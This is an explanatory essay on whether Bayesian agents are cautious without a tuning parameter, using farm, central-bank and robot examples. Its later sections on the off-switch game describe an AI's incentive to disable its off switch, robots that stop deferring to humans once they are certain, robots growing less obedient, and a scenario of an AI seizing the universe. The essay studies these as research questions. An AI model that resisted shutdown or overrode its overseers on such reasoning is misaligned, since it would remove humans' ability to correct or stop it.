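# Does Bayesian decision theory make an agent cautious without a tuning parameter?

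## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

Bayesian decision theory is a method for choosing under uncertainty. An agent (a person, a firm, a program) assigns probabilities to the hypotheses it considers, updates them as data come in, and picks the action with the highest average utility. Some of the statisticians, economists and computer scientists who use it claim that an agent following the method correctly will be careful where it knows little and bold where it knows a lot, without anyone telling it how careful to be. Many other ways of making an agent cautious require someone to choose a number first, such as the weight on a penalty.

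A program chooses the seed for a farm. It can sow the usual variety, or a new one that earns $10,000 more if it suits the soil and $30,000 less if it does not. The program's *prior*, the probability it starts with, is 0.8 that the new variety suits the soil. Its *model class*, the set of hypotheses to which it can give any probability, contains only "suits" and "does not suit". If neither is true, for example because the variety thrives for two years and then exhausts the soil, the program faces *misspecification*. It then cannot learn the truth from any amount of data, because Bayes' rule only moves probability among hypotheses that already have some.

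*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is. Suppose for now that every dollar counts the same, so utility can be measured in thousands of dollars. The *expected utility* of an action is its average utility, weighted by the agent's probabilities. This is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 for the new variety and 0 for the old one, so the program sows the new seed. It would make the same choice whenever its probability of the gain was above 0.75.

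The program then runs a soil test, which comes back bad 10% of the time when the variety suits and 50% of the time when it does not. After a bad result, Bayes' rule gives "suits" a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and "does not suit" a weight of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The probability of "suits" falls from 0.8 to 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, which is called the *posterior*. The expected utility of the new variety is now about −12, so the program stays with the old one.

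Bruinsma, Foong and Turner's *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?* divides the method into the same stages (write down a model, compute the posterior, minimize expected loss) and collects the standard arguments for it. Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Abraham Wald proved that the admissible rules are essentially those that minimize expected loss under some probability distribution. Neither theorem specifies which distribution or utility function to use, and most of the dispute about tuning parameters is about that choice.

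### Conservatism and the number that sets it

*Conservatism* is a preference for known, reversible or already approved actions over uncertain ones, even if that means giving up some expected performance. The old seed is a conservative choice. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, calls such an action "safe". It forgoes peak performance but has predictable results in any state that fits the observations. A *caution setting* is a number, chosen by a designer, that fixes how conservative an agent is.

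The impact penalty is a clear example. Designers of reinforcement learning agents, which learn by maximizing a numerical reward, often forget to say what the agent should leave alone. One remedy charges the agent for changing things. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

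where R_spec is the reward the designer wrote down, b is a baseline state (often the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing), d measures the distance between the actual state s and that baseline, and λ is a single global weight.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tested a penalty of this kind in small grid worlds. Their d measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a collection of other, randomly generated goals. They used λ = 0.67 by default. With λ above 1, the agent never reached its goal. Reaching it ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue none of the other goals, so the scaled penalty was exactly 1 and the net reward, 1 − λ, was negative. In a world where the agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner, it did so when λ was small. Turner and his co-authors suggest starting with a high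 λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues think this is insufficient in general, because the range of useful values can be narrow and a single reduction may skip it, turning an idle agent into an unsafe one. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of test environments for side effects, reports that no single weight is unambiguously best, and *Low impact agency* (2023) treats the use of such a penalty as an open problem even when the measure of impact is correct.

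Part of the problem is that λ is the same everywhere. Suppose the farm's designer sets a penalty of 3 for any departure from the old seed. The penalty blocks a good decision on a field with twenty years of records, where the new variety will almost certainly earn an extra 2. But it allows the program to switch seed on an untested field, where a rough forecast puts the gain at 5. The penalty is too strict in the first case and too loose in the second because it depends on the size of the departure, not on how uncertain the result is.

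Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, makes the same complaint about offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything out. Upadhyay's method adjusts its conservatism from state to state. It beat the fixed-setting method it extends on all nine simulated locomotion tasks, with an average score of 85.2 against 81.6. But it still multiplies an uncertainty estimate by a constant, κ, which Upadhyay sets for each task. On one hopping task, the score was 58.1 at κ = 0 and 13.7 at κ = 1. κ = 0 also did better on a walking task (82.5 against 77.4). Because κ = 0 did better on both tasks and each run used one random seed, these results are better evidence that a heavy penalty can ruin an agent's performance than that each task needs its own κ.

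### The claim at its strongest

A posterior already contains the information that a global weight lacks. Let θ be the extra yield of the new variety on one type of soil. Give it a normal prior with variance τ², and let each trial plot measure θ with noise of variance σ². After n plots the posterior variance is

1 / (1/τ² + n/σ²).

With τ² = 100 and σ² = 25, the variance is 100 before any trial, 20 after one plot and about 1.2 after twenty. The agent has a separate measure of its ignorance about each soil type, which shrinks at the rate the evidence warrants.

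Something similar happens in larger models. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), Ni, Derman and colleagues trained an ensemble on records of only one of two options. An ensemble is a group of models whose disagreement stands in for the width of a posterior. The models disagreed about ten times as much on the unrecorded option as on the recorded one. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), on inferring goals from demonstrations, also describes the posterior as useful for identifying regions that no demonstration has covered.

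In its strongest form, the claim is that an agent that maximizes expected utility under a correct posterior should hold back in unfamiliar situations and act freely in familiar ones, because the posterior is wide where data are scarce and narrow where they are plentiful. The agent should therefore adjust its caution to each case, which no global λ can do.

The essay *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* goes further and argues that other kinds of caution are at best an indirect way to do what a Bayesian mixture does directly. Someone who prefers to maximize the minimum over several candidate utility functions ought to have a reason to expect this to work, and they can build that reason into the mixture's probabilities and utilities. The mixture also lets them trade protection off against other gains, which the minimum rule does not. If one valued quantity is already negative,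 an agent following the minimum rule would give up any amount of another for a tiny chance of improving the first. One commenter objects that this argument assumes an indifferent world. If an enemy has mined the possible roads so as to do the most damage, the sensible probabilities are themselves worst-case ones. The objection is fair, but it applies only where somebody is choosing against the agent.

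### Two routes from uncertainty to caution

A wide posterior changes what an agent does only if something makes the width a reason to prefer the default. Under expected utility, this can happen in two ways.

One is *curvature*, the rate at which extra gains lose value in the utility function. If each further dollar is worth less than the one before, a loss of $30,000 lowers utility by more than three gains of $10,000 would raise it. If the loss counts as 45 units instead of 30, the new seed has an expected utility of 8 − 9 = −1, and the program keeps the old variety even though its probabilities haven't changed. More curvature means more aversion to risk, and somebody may have to decide how much there is. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, for instance, proposes that AI companies try to train their systems to be risk-averse in resources. A system with linear utility and an even chance of seizing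 the universe would want more than half of it in return for cooperating.

The other is the chance to learn before acting. If utility is again a straight line and the program can wait for the soil test, it will sow the new variety only after a good result. This gives it 0.72 × 10 − 0.10 × 30 = 4.2 on average, against 2 for sowing at once. The difference, 2.2, is the *value of information*, the gain in expected utility from learning something before acting. The program should wait if the test costs less than $2,200. Free information never has negative value to such an agent, since the agent can ignore the result, and it has zero value if no possible result would change the decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this reasoning to show when a robot gains by deferring to a human.

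Uncertainty can also make an agent bolder, when the only way to learn is to take the risk. Suppose there is no soil test, the probability that the new seed suits is 0.7, and one harvest shows whether it does. Sowing the new seed for a single season is worth 7 − 9 = −2 on average, so the program would not do it. Over two seasons, trying the new seed is worth 5. The program loses 2 on average in the first season and earns 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average in the second, since it will sow the new seed again only if it suits.

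### Why a linear objective ignores the width

Take away both curvature and learning, and the width of the posterior drops out of the decision. Let utility be linear in the unknown quantity, so that u(a, θ) = f(a) + g(a) · θ for each action a. Then

E[u(a, θ) | data] = f(a) + g(a) · E[θ | data].

Only the posterior mean appears on the right-hand side, so the agent chooses exactly as it would if it were certain that θ equalled that mean. An expected gain of 2 with a standard deviation of 10, on soil nobody has tried, leads to the same choice as an expected gain of 2 with a standard deviation of 1. In the seed example, the bad soil test made the program careful only because it lowered the mean.

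The result carries over to an agent that acts many times. Let R be an unknown reward function with posterior mean R̄, and let J_R(π) be the discounted total reward from following a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) when R is the true reward. Then

E_R[J_R(π)] = E_R E_π[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E_π[Σ γᵗ R̄(sₜ)] = J_R̄(π),

where sₜ is the state at time t and γ is the discount factor. The middle step exchanges the two averages, which is legitimate because the states the agent visits do not depend on R. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) gives a proof along these lines and credits an earlier version to Ramachandran and Amir in 2007. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relies on the same linearity to show that the best policy for the mean reward also minimizes expected regret, the shortfall from what the agent could have earned had it known R.

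The exchange fails once the agent can observe evidence about R and respond to it, because the states it visits then depend on R. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent may replace a distribution over rewards with its mean only if it cannot learn more about the reward. The post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* uses this point to argue against the intuition that an agent unsure of its own utility function will be conservative. An agent that expects no future observation to change its beliefs acts on the weighted average of its candidate utility functions, however unsure it is.

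The proof also covers unknown rewards better than unknown dynamics. If a robot must cross the same bridge twice, and each crossing succeeds independently with the same unknown probability θ, it succeeds overall with probability θ². The average of θ² is the squared mean of θ plus its variance, so for a given mean, more uncertainty about θ raises the expected chance of success and favours crossing.

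Curvature in the utility function does not account for every intuition about caution either. *Cautiousness* (Compte and Postlewaite, 2012) describes Tom, who has worked out his probabilities for an unfamiliar problem but regards them as little more than a guess. He feels he should be more careful, but the calculation gives him no reason to be, because his expected utilities would be the same if he had reached those probabilities from far more evidence. A prior over priors does not help him, since for a single choice it averages out to one set of probabilities. A more curved utility function also fails to distinguish the guess from a well-founded estimate, because expected utility is linear in probabilities however curved it is in money. Tom's lack of confidence can affect the calculation only if he can learn more before he chooses.

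Some researchers change the objective so that width does matter. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions work that replaces expected return with conditional value-at-risk, which Simeone defines as the average utility over the worst fraction α of cases. A smaller α makes the agent more conservative, so α is a caution setting, like λ.

### Three readings of "no tuning parameter"

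The weakest reading of the claim is that the formula contains no penalty weight λ. That is true, since the agent maximizes E[u(a, θ) | data]. But a number removed from the formula can still be needed elsewhere. Turner and colleagues say that λ loosely expresses the designer's beliefs about how far the reward might be misspecified, and a Bayesian would put beliefs of that kind in the prior.

A stronger reading is that no choice by the designer sets the level of caution. One difficulty is that the designer chooses the prior variance τ². This choice hardly matters after many trials, when n/σ² dominates the variance formula, but with no trials the posterior variance is τ² itself. In a wholly new situation, where caution is most needed, the designer's choice therefore fixes how uncertain the agent is. The designer also chooses the curvature of the utility function and the model of what counts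 as evidence.

The most demanding reading of the claim is that the agent stays cautious when its models are wrong. Simeone notes that selecting a model class biases any decision maker who relies on it, and that the agent's expected utility reliably predicts its performance only if the assumed model is valid. Width measures how much the hypotheses in the class disagree with one another, not how far they all are from the truth. In the earlier example, the seed exhausts the soil after two years. If a good harvest has probability 0.9 when the variety suits and 0.2 when it does not, two good harvests raise the program's probability of "suits" from 0.8 to about 0.99, just before the crop fails. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* supports Bayesian mixtures but acknowledges the same weakness. If an agent's candidate utility functions all omit some variable that people care about, the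 agent may push that variable to an extreme, and averaging over those functions will not stop it.

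## A policymaker unsure how strongly a policy works

A central bank wants to raise output by $10 billion by cutting interest rates, but it knows only roughly how much output each cut adds. Brainard's *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967) showed that this uncertainty changes how large the best policy is, and the result became the standard argument in economics for moving cautiously. Research described in the Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* started from Brainard's result and asked whether central banks should change interest rates more slowly than they would if they knew the effects. Brainard's model is about as favourable a case as one can find for the claim that a Bayesian agent needs no caution setting.

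### Brainard's model

Let u be the size of the policy and b the effect of one unit of it, so that the outcome is bu. The bank's probabilities for b have mean m and variance s². It wants the outcome to equal a target T, and its loss is the squared miss, (bu − T)². Averaging over b gives

E[(bu − T)²] = (mu − T)² + s²u².

The first term is the squared miss if b were exactly m. The second is the variance of the outcome, which grows with the size of the policy. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2m(mu − T) + 2s²u = 0, and so

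u = mT / (m² + s²).

With m = 1 and T = 10, the results are:

| s | Best policy u | Expected loss | Expected loss if the bank ignores s and sets u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 80 | 400 |

Doing nothing gives a loss of 100 in every row, because the outcome misses the target by 10. A bank that treats b as certain does no better than doing nothing when s is 1, and its loss is four times as large as that of doing nothing when s is 2.

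The term s²u² has the same form as the impact penalty λ · d. It penalizes the squared distance between the bank's policy and doing nothing, with s² in place of λ. The value of s² comes from the posterior instead of being set by hand, so it differs between instruments and falls as evidence accumulates.

When s is 0.5, the bank aims at 8 instead of 10 because it is willing to miss the target on average in return for a less variable outcome, as Barlevy (2010) explains in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*. Only uncertainty about the policy's effect makes the bank hold back. Suppose a random shock to the economy, independent of b and with mean zero and variance v, also moves the outcome. The shock adds v to the expected loss whatever the bank does, so the best policy stays the same however large v is.

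If the shock and b have covariance c, the best policy becomes (mT − c)/(m² + s²). A negative c means the policy tends to work better when the economy is weaker. With m = 1, s = 0.5 and c = −2.5, the bank goes back to u = 10, although it is as unsure about b as before.

Brainard's bank also acts only once. A bank that acts repeatedly has a reason to be bolder, because a larger policy gives it a more precise estimate of b to use in later decisions. If the shock has a standard deviation of 5, a policy of 5 gives an estimate of b with a standard error of 1, and a policy of 10 gives one with a standard error of 0.5.

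### From an estimate to a policy

In practice the bank estimates m and s from data. In *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026) consider a policy with a target of 1 and an estimated effect X, whose standard error σ is known. Under a diffuse prior, which spreads its weight evenly over all possible effects, Brainard's formula becomes X/(X² + σ²). They trace this rule back to Fisher in 1962.

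It is common in applied work to treat the estimate X as exact and set the policy to 1/X. When X is near zero, 1/X is enormous, and X falls near zero often enough to make the expected loss infinite for any true effect other than zero. When the true effect is one standard error in size, the 1/X rule has a 31% chance of leaving the bank worse off than doing nothing. The Bayesian policy never exceeds 1/(2σ), and for estimates smaller than σ it shrinks towards zero as the estimate does.

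Worst-case planning is more cautious still. If the bank has more than one target, the rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss is to do nothing, whatever the data show, because the policy might improve one target only by worsening another. With a single instrument, Montiel Olea and his co-authors find that the Bayesian rule's expected loss is at most 10.4% above that of doing nothing, and well below it for most possible effects. When they applied the rule to monetary policy, the resulting changes were noticeably smaller than those under 1/X-style rules, but often still decisive. This is good evidence for the claim, because the rule performs well over a wide range of true effects without tuning.

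The prior still matters. Suppose the estimate is 1, its standard error is 1 and the target is 10. The diffuse prior gives a policy of 5. A prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, perhaps drawn from other countries' experience, gives 8.3. A sceptical prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives 6.7. This is also bolder than the policy under the diffuse prior, because the sceptical prior halves the bank's estimate of the effect, and a weaker instrument has to be used more to reach the target.

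Bias is a more serious problem, because the standard error measures only random error and not whether an estimate is systematically too high or too low. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that the Bayesian rule's worst-case loss depends sensitively on bias, and they advise policymakers to prefer a noisy, unbiased estimate to a precise one that may be moderately biased. In the second row of the table, the bank believes that b is 1, give or take 0.5, and sets u = 8, which is the best choice given that belief. If b is really 3, the outcome is 24 and the loss is 196, almost twice the loss from doing nothing.

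### When uncertainty calls for stronger action

Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found that uncertainty can also lead a central bank to respond more aggressively to a shock. In his model, uncertainty about most parameters dampens the response, much as in Brainard's. But if the bank is unsure about the persistence of inflation, meaning how much of this period's inflation carries over into the next, a stronger response may be best because it reduces uncertainty about future inflation.

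*Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (Pinkwart, 2010) models a central bank that knows the mean and variance of α, the persistence of inflation, but not its value. With inflation measured from its target, next period's inflation is α times current inflation, plus β times the output gap (how far output is above its normal level), plus a shock. Raising the interest rate lowers the output gap one period later. The bank minimizes the expected discounted sum of squared inflation plus w times the squared output gap. Uncertainty about α makes policy stronger if w is above zero. If w is zero, the bank cares only about inflation, and the uncertainty doesn't affect its policy.

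A stripped-down version shows why. Inflation is 5 points above target. The bank can remove v points of it now, at a cost of 2v² in lost output. A fraction a of what remains persists into the next period, where a has mean 0.8 and variance σ². The expected loss is

2v² + (5 − v)² + (0.8² + σ²)(5 − v)².

The best v is about 2.25 if σ is 0 and 2.5 if σ is 0.6. The uncertainty multiplies the remaining inflation, so the bank leaves less of it. If the bank put no weight on lost output, it would remove all 5 points in both cases, because no inflation would remain for the uncertainty to multiply.

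In Brainard's model the uncertain number multiplies the policy, and in Söderström's it multiplies the problem the policy is meant to solve. Shupp (1976), in *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies*, had already found that uncertainty about the policy's coefficient weakens the best policy, while uncertainty about the coefficient on the current state of the economy strengthens it. An agent that maximizes expected utility may therefore respond to greater uncertainty by moving further from the status quo. In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024) argue that, because of high uncertainty about wages, profits and prices after the pandemic, it was best for the European Central Bank to raise interest rates earlier than it would have if it had fully understood how shocks fed into inflation.

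Pinkwart also shows that the result can depend on a seemingly minor choice about how to measure inflation. He asks why Söderström found no effect when the bank cares only about inflation, although Craine had found one in a single-target model in 1979. Söderström measures inflation from its target and assumes that persistence is independent of the inflation shock. Pinkwart makes the same assumption but measures inflation from zero. The uncertain α then multiplies all of inflation, including the targeted part, and the bank sets a higher interest rate even when inflation is on target and the output gap is zero. Pinkwart says neither version is obviously right. Each implies a different covariance between persistence and the shock, so choosing how to measure inflation also determines that covariance, even if the modeller doesn't consider it.

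### Risk aversion as a penalty weight

Brainard's formula contains no number for risk aversion because squaring the miss settles the curvature in advance. Suppose b is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, which gives the same mean and variance as the second row of the table. The best policy under squared loss is 8. If the loss is the plain size of the miss, it is 6.7, and if the loss is the fourth power of the miss, it is 9.2. The bank's beliefs are identical each time. (The most curved loss leads to the boldest policy here because, at u = 8, the larger of the two possible misses is an undershoot of 6.)

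Other models leave the curvature adjustable. Take an investor with exponential utility, −exp(−g · gain), where g measures risk aversion. The investor puts a stake x into an asset whose return is normally distributed with mean m and variance s². The gain, x times the return, is then also normal, and the standard formula for the average of an exponential gives an expected utility of

−exp(−g · (mx − (g/2) · s²x²)).

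This is largest when the expression in the inner brackets is largest. So the investor maximizes

mx − (g/2) · s²x²,

which is the mean gain minus g/2 times its variance. Setting the derivative, m − g s²x, to zero gives

x = m / (g s²).

If money is measured in millions of dollars, with m = 0.1 and s = 0.2, an investor with g = 2 stakes $1.25 million, and one with g = 10 stakes $250,000.

The two investors agree about every probability, yet one stakes five times as much as the other. As with the impact penalty, they maximize expected reward minus a weight times a penalty, and here the weight is g/2. The Bayesian version improves the penalty by using variance, which depends on how much is known about each field, unlike the farm's flat charge of 3. If s halves, the stake quadruples without anyone adjusting anything. But g still sets the overall level of the stake, and the posterior determines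 only how it varies from one situation to another.

(The match between risk aversion and a variance penalty is exact only for exponential utility and normal returns. If large losses are common enough, exponential utility can assign minus infinity to any stake at all.)

### Rabin's calibration theorem

Choosing g based on the small bets that people turn down leads to absurd results, as the economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If this person maximizes expected utility, with utility a function of total wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

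A person who refuses the bet values the next $110 no more than the last $100 they have. On average, a dollar above their current wealth is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar below it. Since each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, a dollar at the top of this $210 range is worth at most 10/11 as much as one at the bottom. The person would still refuse the bet if they were richer, so the value of an extra dollar falls by at least another eleventh with every further $210. After $21,000, it is less than a ten-thousandth of what it was at the start. Further gains eventually add almost nothing, and no prize makes up for the loss of $1,000.

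With exponential utility, refusing the small bet requires a g of at least about 0.00091 per dollar. An investor accepts an even chance of losing L or gaining G only if exp(gL) + exp(−gG) is at most 2. At g = 0.00091, the first term alone exceeds 2 when L is above about $760, so the investor refuses the bet however large G is.

The calculation also works in reverse. Someone barely willing to accept an even chance of losing $10,000 or gaining $15,000 has a g of about 0.000033, which seems reasonably cautious. But the same person would accept an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $100.33, so curvature that is sensible for large decisions produces almost no caution in small ones.

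A Bayesian can answer that this is as it should be, and that many seemingly small decisions are parts of a large one. A company that sows a thousand fields with the same untested seed is making one large decision, since if one field fails, the others probably will too. This is right, and an agent that models the link between the fields will take it into account. But it doesn't help when a small decision is isolated and the designer still wants the agent to be careful. The caution then has to come from the value of information or from an explicit penalty in the utility function.

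Giving up expected utility does not automatically remove the difficulty. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to general alternatives. Rabin suspected that people refuse small bets mainly because of loss aversion, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, both measured from some reference point. An agent with loss aversion can be careful about small stakes without being absurdly cautious about large ones, but someone has to choose the reference point and how much more heavily to weigh losses.

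### Can the designer find out g by asking?

Defenders of the Bayesian claim reply that curvature, unlike a penalty weight, is a fact about somebody's preferences, which the designer can discover by asking rather than adjust until the agent behaves well. If an investor says that a chance of gaining $15,000 would just compensate for an equal chance of losing $10,000, this answer fixes g at about 0.000033. It also fixes the best stake in every asset the investor will consider, so, they argue, the designer has nothing left to adjust. If the investor later turns down a stake that the formula recommends, the answer, the probabilities or the form of the utility function was wrong, and further questions can help to show which.

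The reply is right that λ and g differ. A designer can judge whether λ has the right value only by the agent's behaviour, whereas g can be right or wrong about something outside that behaviour.

Rabin's theorem makes the reply harder to apply, however. The same investor might well also refuse the bet of $100 against $110, which implies a g about 28 times as large. The formula for the best stake then gives two stakes that differ by the same factor. The designer can defensibly treat the small-bet answer as a mistake, perhaps caused by loss aversion, and use the large-stakes answer, as most economists probably would for an investment program. But the designer still decides which of the investor's answers count, and that decision sets the level of caution.

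It is also unclear whether an agent should copy the attitude to risk it finds. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, review evidence that most people, in most circumstances, show some risk aversion that departs from expected utility maximization. If so, the interviewer is looking for a g that does not exist. Clatterbuck et al. are unsure whether an AI agent acting for a risk-averse user should be risk-averse too, though they find the idea natural. They are equally unsure how to build in such an attitude or what would justify it.

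### When the reward is only a proxy

Asking people how they feel about a gamble works best when the outcomes are things they already care about, such as losing $10,000 of their own money. Many artificial agents instead maximize a proxy, which is a score that a designer wrote down because it usually correlates with what the designer wants. People cannot say how they feel about an even chance of losing 10,000 points unless they know what the points stand for.

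The scale of the points is also arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the numbers in the reward function without changing any preference. An agent with linear utility then makes the same choices as before, but an agent with exponential utility and an unchanged g cuts its stakes to a tenth.

Sometimes the designer knows how the proxy relates to the real goal. If a farm program earns points for tonnes harvested and its owner cares about profit, the designer can calculate the profit from each harvest and apply the owner's g to it. If the price falls when the harvest is large, utility is a curved function of tonnes even for an owner who isn't averse to financial risk. The defender's reply still holds in this case, because the prices and the owner's attitude to risk are both matters of fact.

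When the designer does not know the relation, nobody's answers determine the curvature of the score. The designer can still tune the agent in the ordinary sense, by choosing a g, running the agent, and changing g if the behaviour looks too reckless or too timid. Some proposals explicitly recommend choosing curvature for its effects. Forethought argues for risk-averse AI systems on the grounds that they should be easier to make deals with. A company that followed this proposal would be setting its systems' risk aversion rather than discovering it.

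More curvature can even strengthen the agent's preference for a harmful option. Suppose the farm program earns a point per tonne for this year's harvest. The old variety yields 8 tonnes on average, with a variance of 4. A new one yields 10 tonnes with no variance, but exhausts the soil, which the points do not reflect. With the variance penalty, the old variety scores 8 − 2g and the new one scores 10, so the new variety's lead grows from 2 points at g = 0 to 4 points at g = 1. Risk aversion penalizes only variation in the agent's score, so it does not protect the owner from soil damage that the score leaves out.

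## A robot deciding whether to let a human switch it off

An agent with linear utility can still be cautious if it can learn something before it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues isolated this source of caution in the off-switch game. A machine cannot achieve its goal once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to disable its off switch. In response to this worry, they asked whether a robot would leave the switch alone if its goal was to maximize a human's utility and it was unsure what that utility was.

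### The game

The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U and the robot does not. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, which yields U if the human lets it go ahead and 0 if she switches the robot off.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

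Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Theorem 1 covers a rational human, who allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then yields U or 0, whichever is larger. The average of the larger number cannot be below E[U] or below 0, so Δ is never negative. Compared with acting at once, waiting avoids the losses that the human would block. Compared with switching off, it secures the gains that she would allow. Δ is the smaller of these two advantages:

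Δ = min{Pr(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0], Pr(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0]}.

This is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is 99% sure the action is good.

The result holds only if the human's choice depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off with some fixed probability, waiting would yield only a fraction of E[U], and the robot would do at least as well by acting or by switching itself off.

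### Booking a hotel

Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, illustrates the theorem with an example that Neth (2025) retells in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. A robot assistant can book an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the value of the booking to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is worth 30 on average when she does, so asking is worth 18. The extra 8 comes from the 40% chance that she prevents a loss averaging 20.

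Neth then makes the robot more confident, with a range from −10 to 90. Booking is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so asking is still better, but only by 0.5.

Suppose answering the question takes time and attention worth 1 unit to Alice. The table adds a third belief, with the same mean as the second and a slightly wider range.

| Belief about U | Book at once | Ask, if free | Ask, at a cost of 1 | Choice when asking costs 1 |
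|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 17 | Ask |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 39.5 | Book |
| −20 to 100 | 40 | 41.7 | 40.7 | Ask |

The robot asks in the first row and books in the second, though nobody has adjusted a caution setting. This matches the Bayesian claim. Since the robot's utility is linear in U, all of its caution comes from the value of information. The first two ranges are equally wide, but the robot asks in the first row because a refusal is fairly likely there and would save a lot.

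The game is an application of I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never has negative value. If an agent can observe some evidence e before choosing an action f, then

Σₑ p(e) · max_f E[f | e] ≥ max_f E[f].

The left-hand side is the value of learning before choosing, and the right-hand side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because the agent can always ignore the evidence and take the action that looks best now.

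Good's theorem assumes that the evidence is free and affects only the agent's beliefs, and that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. The assumption that evidence is free matters a great deal in the off-switch game. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the off-switch game's main results need human feedback to be free. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove that if messages have a cost, a robot that is certain of the human's utility never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

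### The prior and the human's error rate

The second and third rows of the table differ only in the prior. Both robots expect the booking to be worth 40, but one allows for losses of up to 10 and the other for losses of up to 20. If the robot has never booked anything for Alice, the designer's choice of −10 or −20 as the prior's lower limit determines whether it asks.

The robot also needs a model of how reliable the human is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They model a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake:

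π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

When β is close to 0 she is rational, and when it is very large she decides by tossing a coin. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², their Theorem 2 gives

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C),

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's own best guess. The slope is large when small differences in value have a strong effect on her decision. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. It waits when the first term is larger.

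For this particular human, the boundary simplifies to

β < σ² / (2|μ|).

When μ is positive, the robot believes a gain of size u is exp(2μu/σ²) times as likely as a loss of the same size. The human is exp(u/β) times as likely to switch the robot off when facing the loss as when facing the gain. Her refusal is therefore worth heeding if 1/β is larger than 2μ/σ², which is the same condition rearranged.

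With μ = 10 and σ = 10, the robot waits only if β is below 5. A human with β = 5 wrongly allows a loss of 10 about 12% of the time. Doubling the standard deviation to σ = 20 quadruples the noise the robot tolerates, to β = 20, at which the human wrongly allows the same loss 38% of the time.

Like an investor's risk aversion g, β is a fact about a person that a designer could measure. But a person's choices can appear noisy even when she isn't careless. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon consider someone who must choose between two options that she cannot compare. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and a robot that assumes she can always rank them will treat the reversal as an error and defer to her less.

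A designer who wants more deference could make the robot less certain than the evidence warrants, but the extra variance would then be a caution setting like λ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this with robots serving customers whose preferences varied. More uncertainty always strengthened the incentive to wait, but the robots produced the most value when their variance equalled that of the true posterior. Past that point they asked too often to be useful, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

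Exact Bayesian calculation may matter less than having some measure of uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned someone's utility from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Robots using three different approximations to the posterior sometimes deferred, at similar rates. These results support the claim only for robots that start with a suitable prior. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the human and robot share the same prior, which they say is unlikely in real applications.

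### When there is nothing left to learn

A robot that values the off switch as a source of information needs the switch less as it learns. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that inferred a human's preferences from a series of orders, some of them mistaken. The robot became less obedient over time, and eventually followed her orders only when they were the best ones available.

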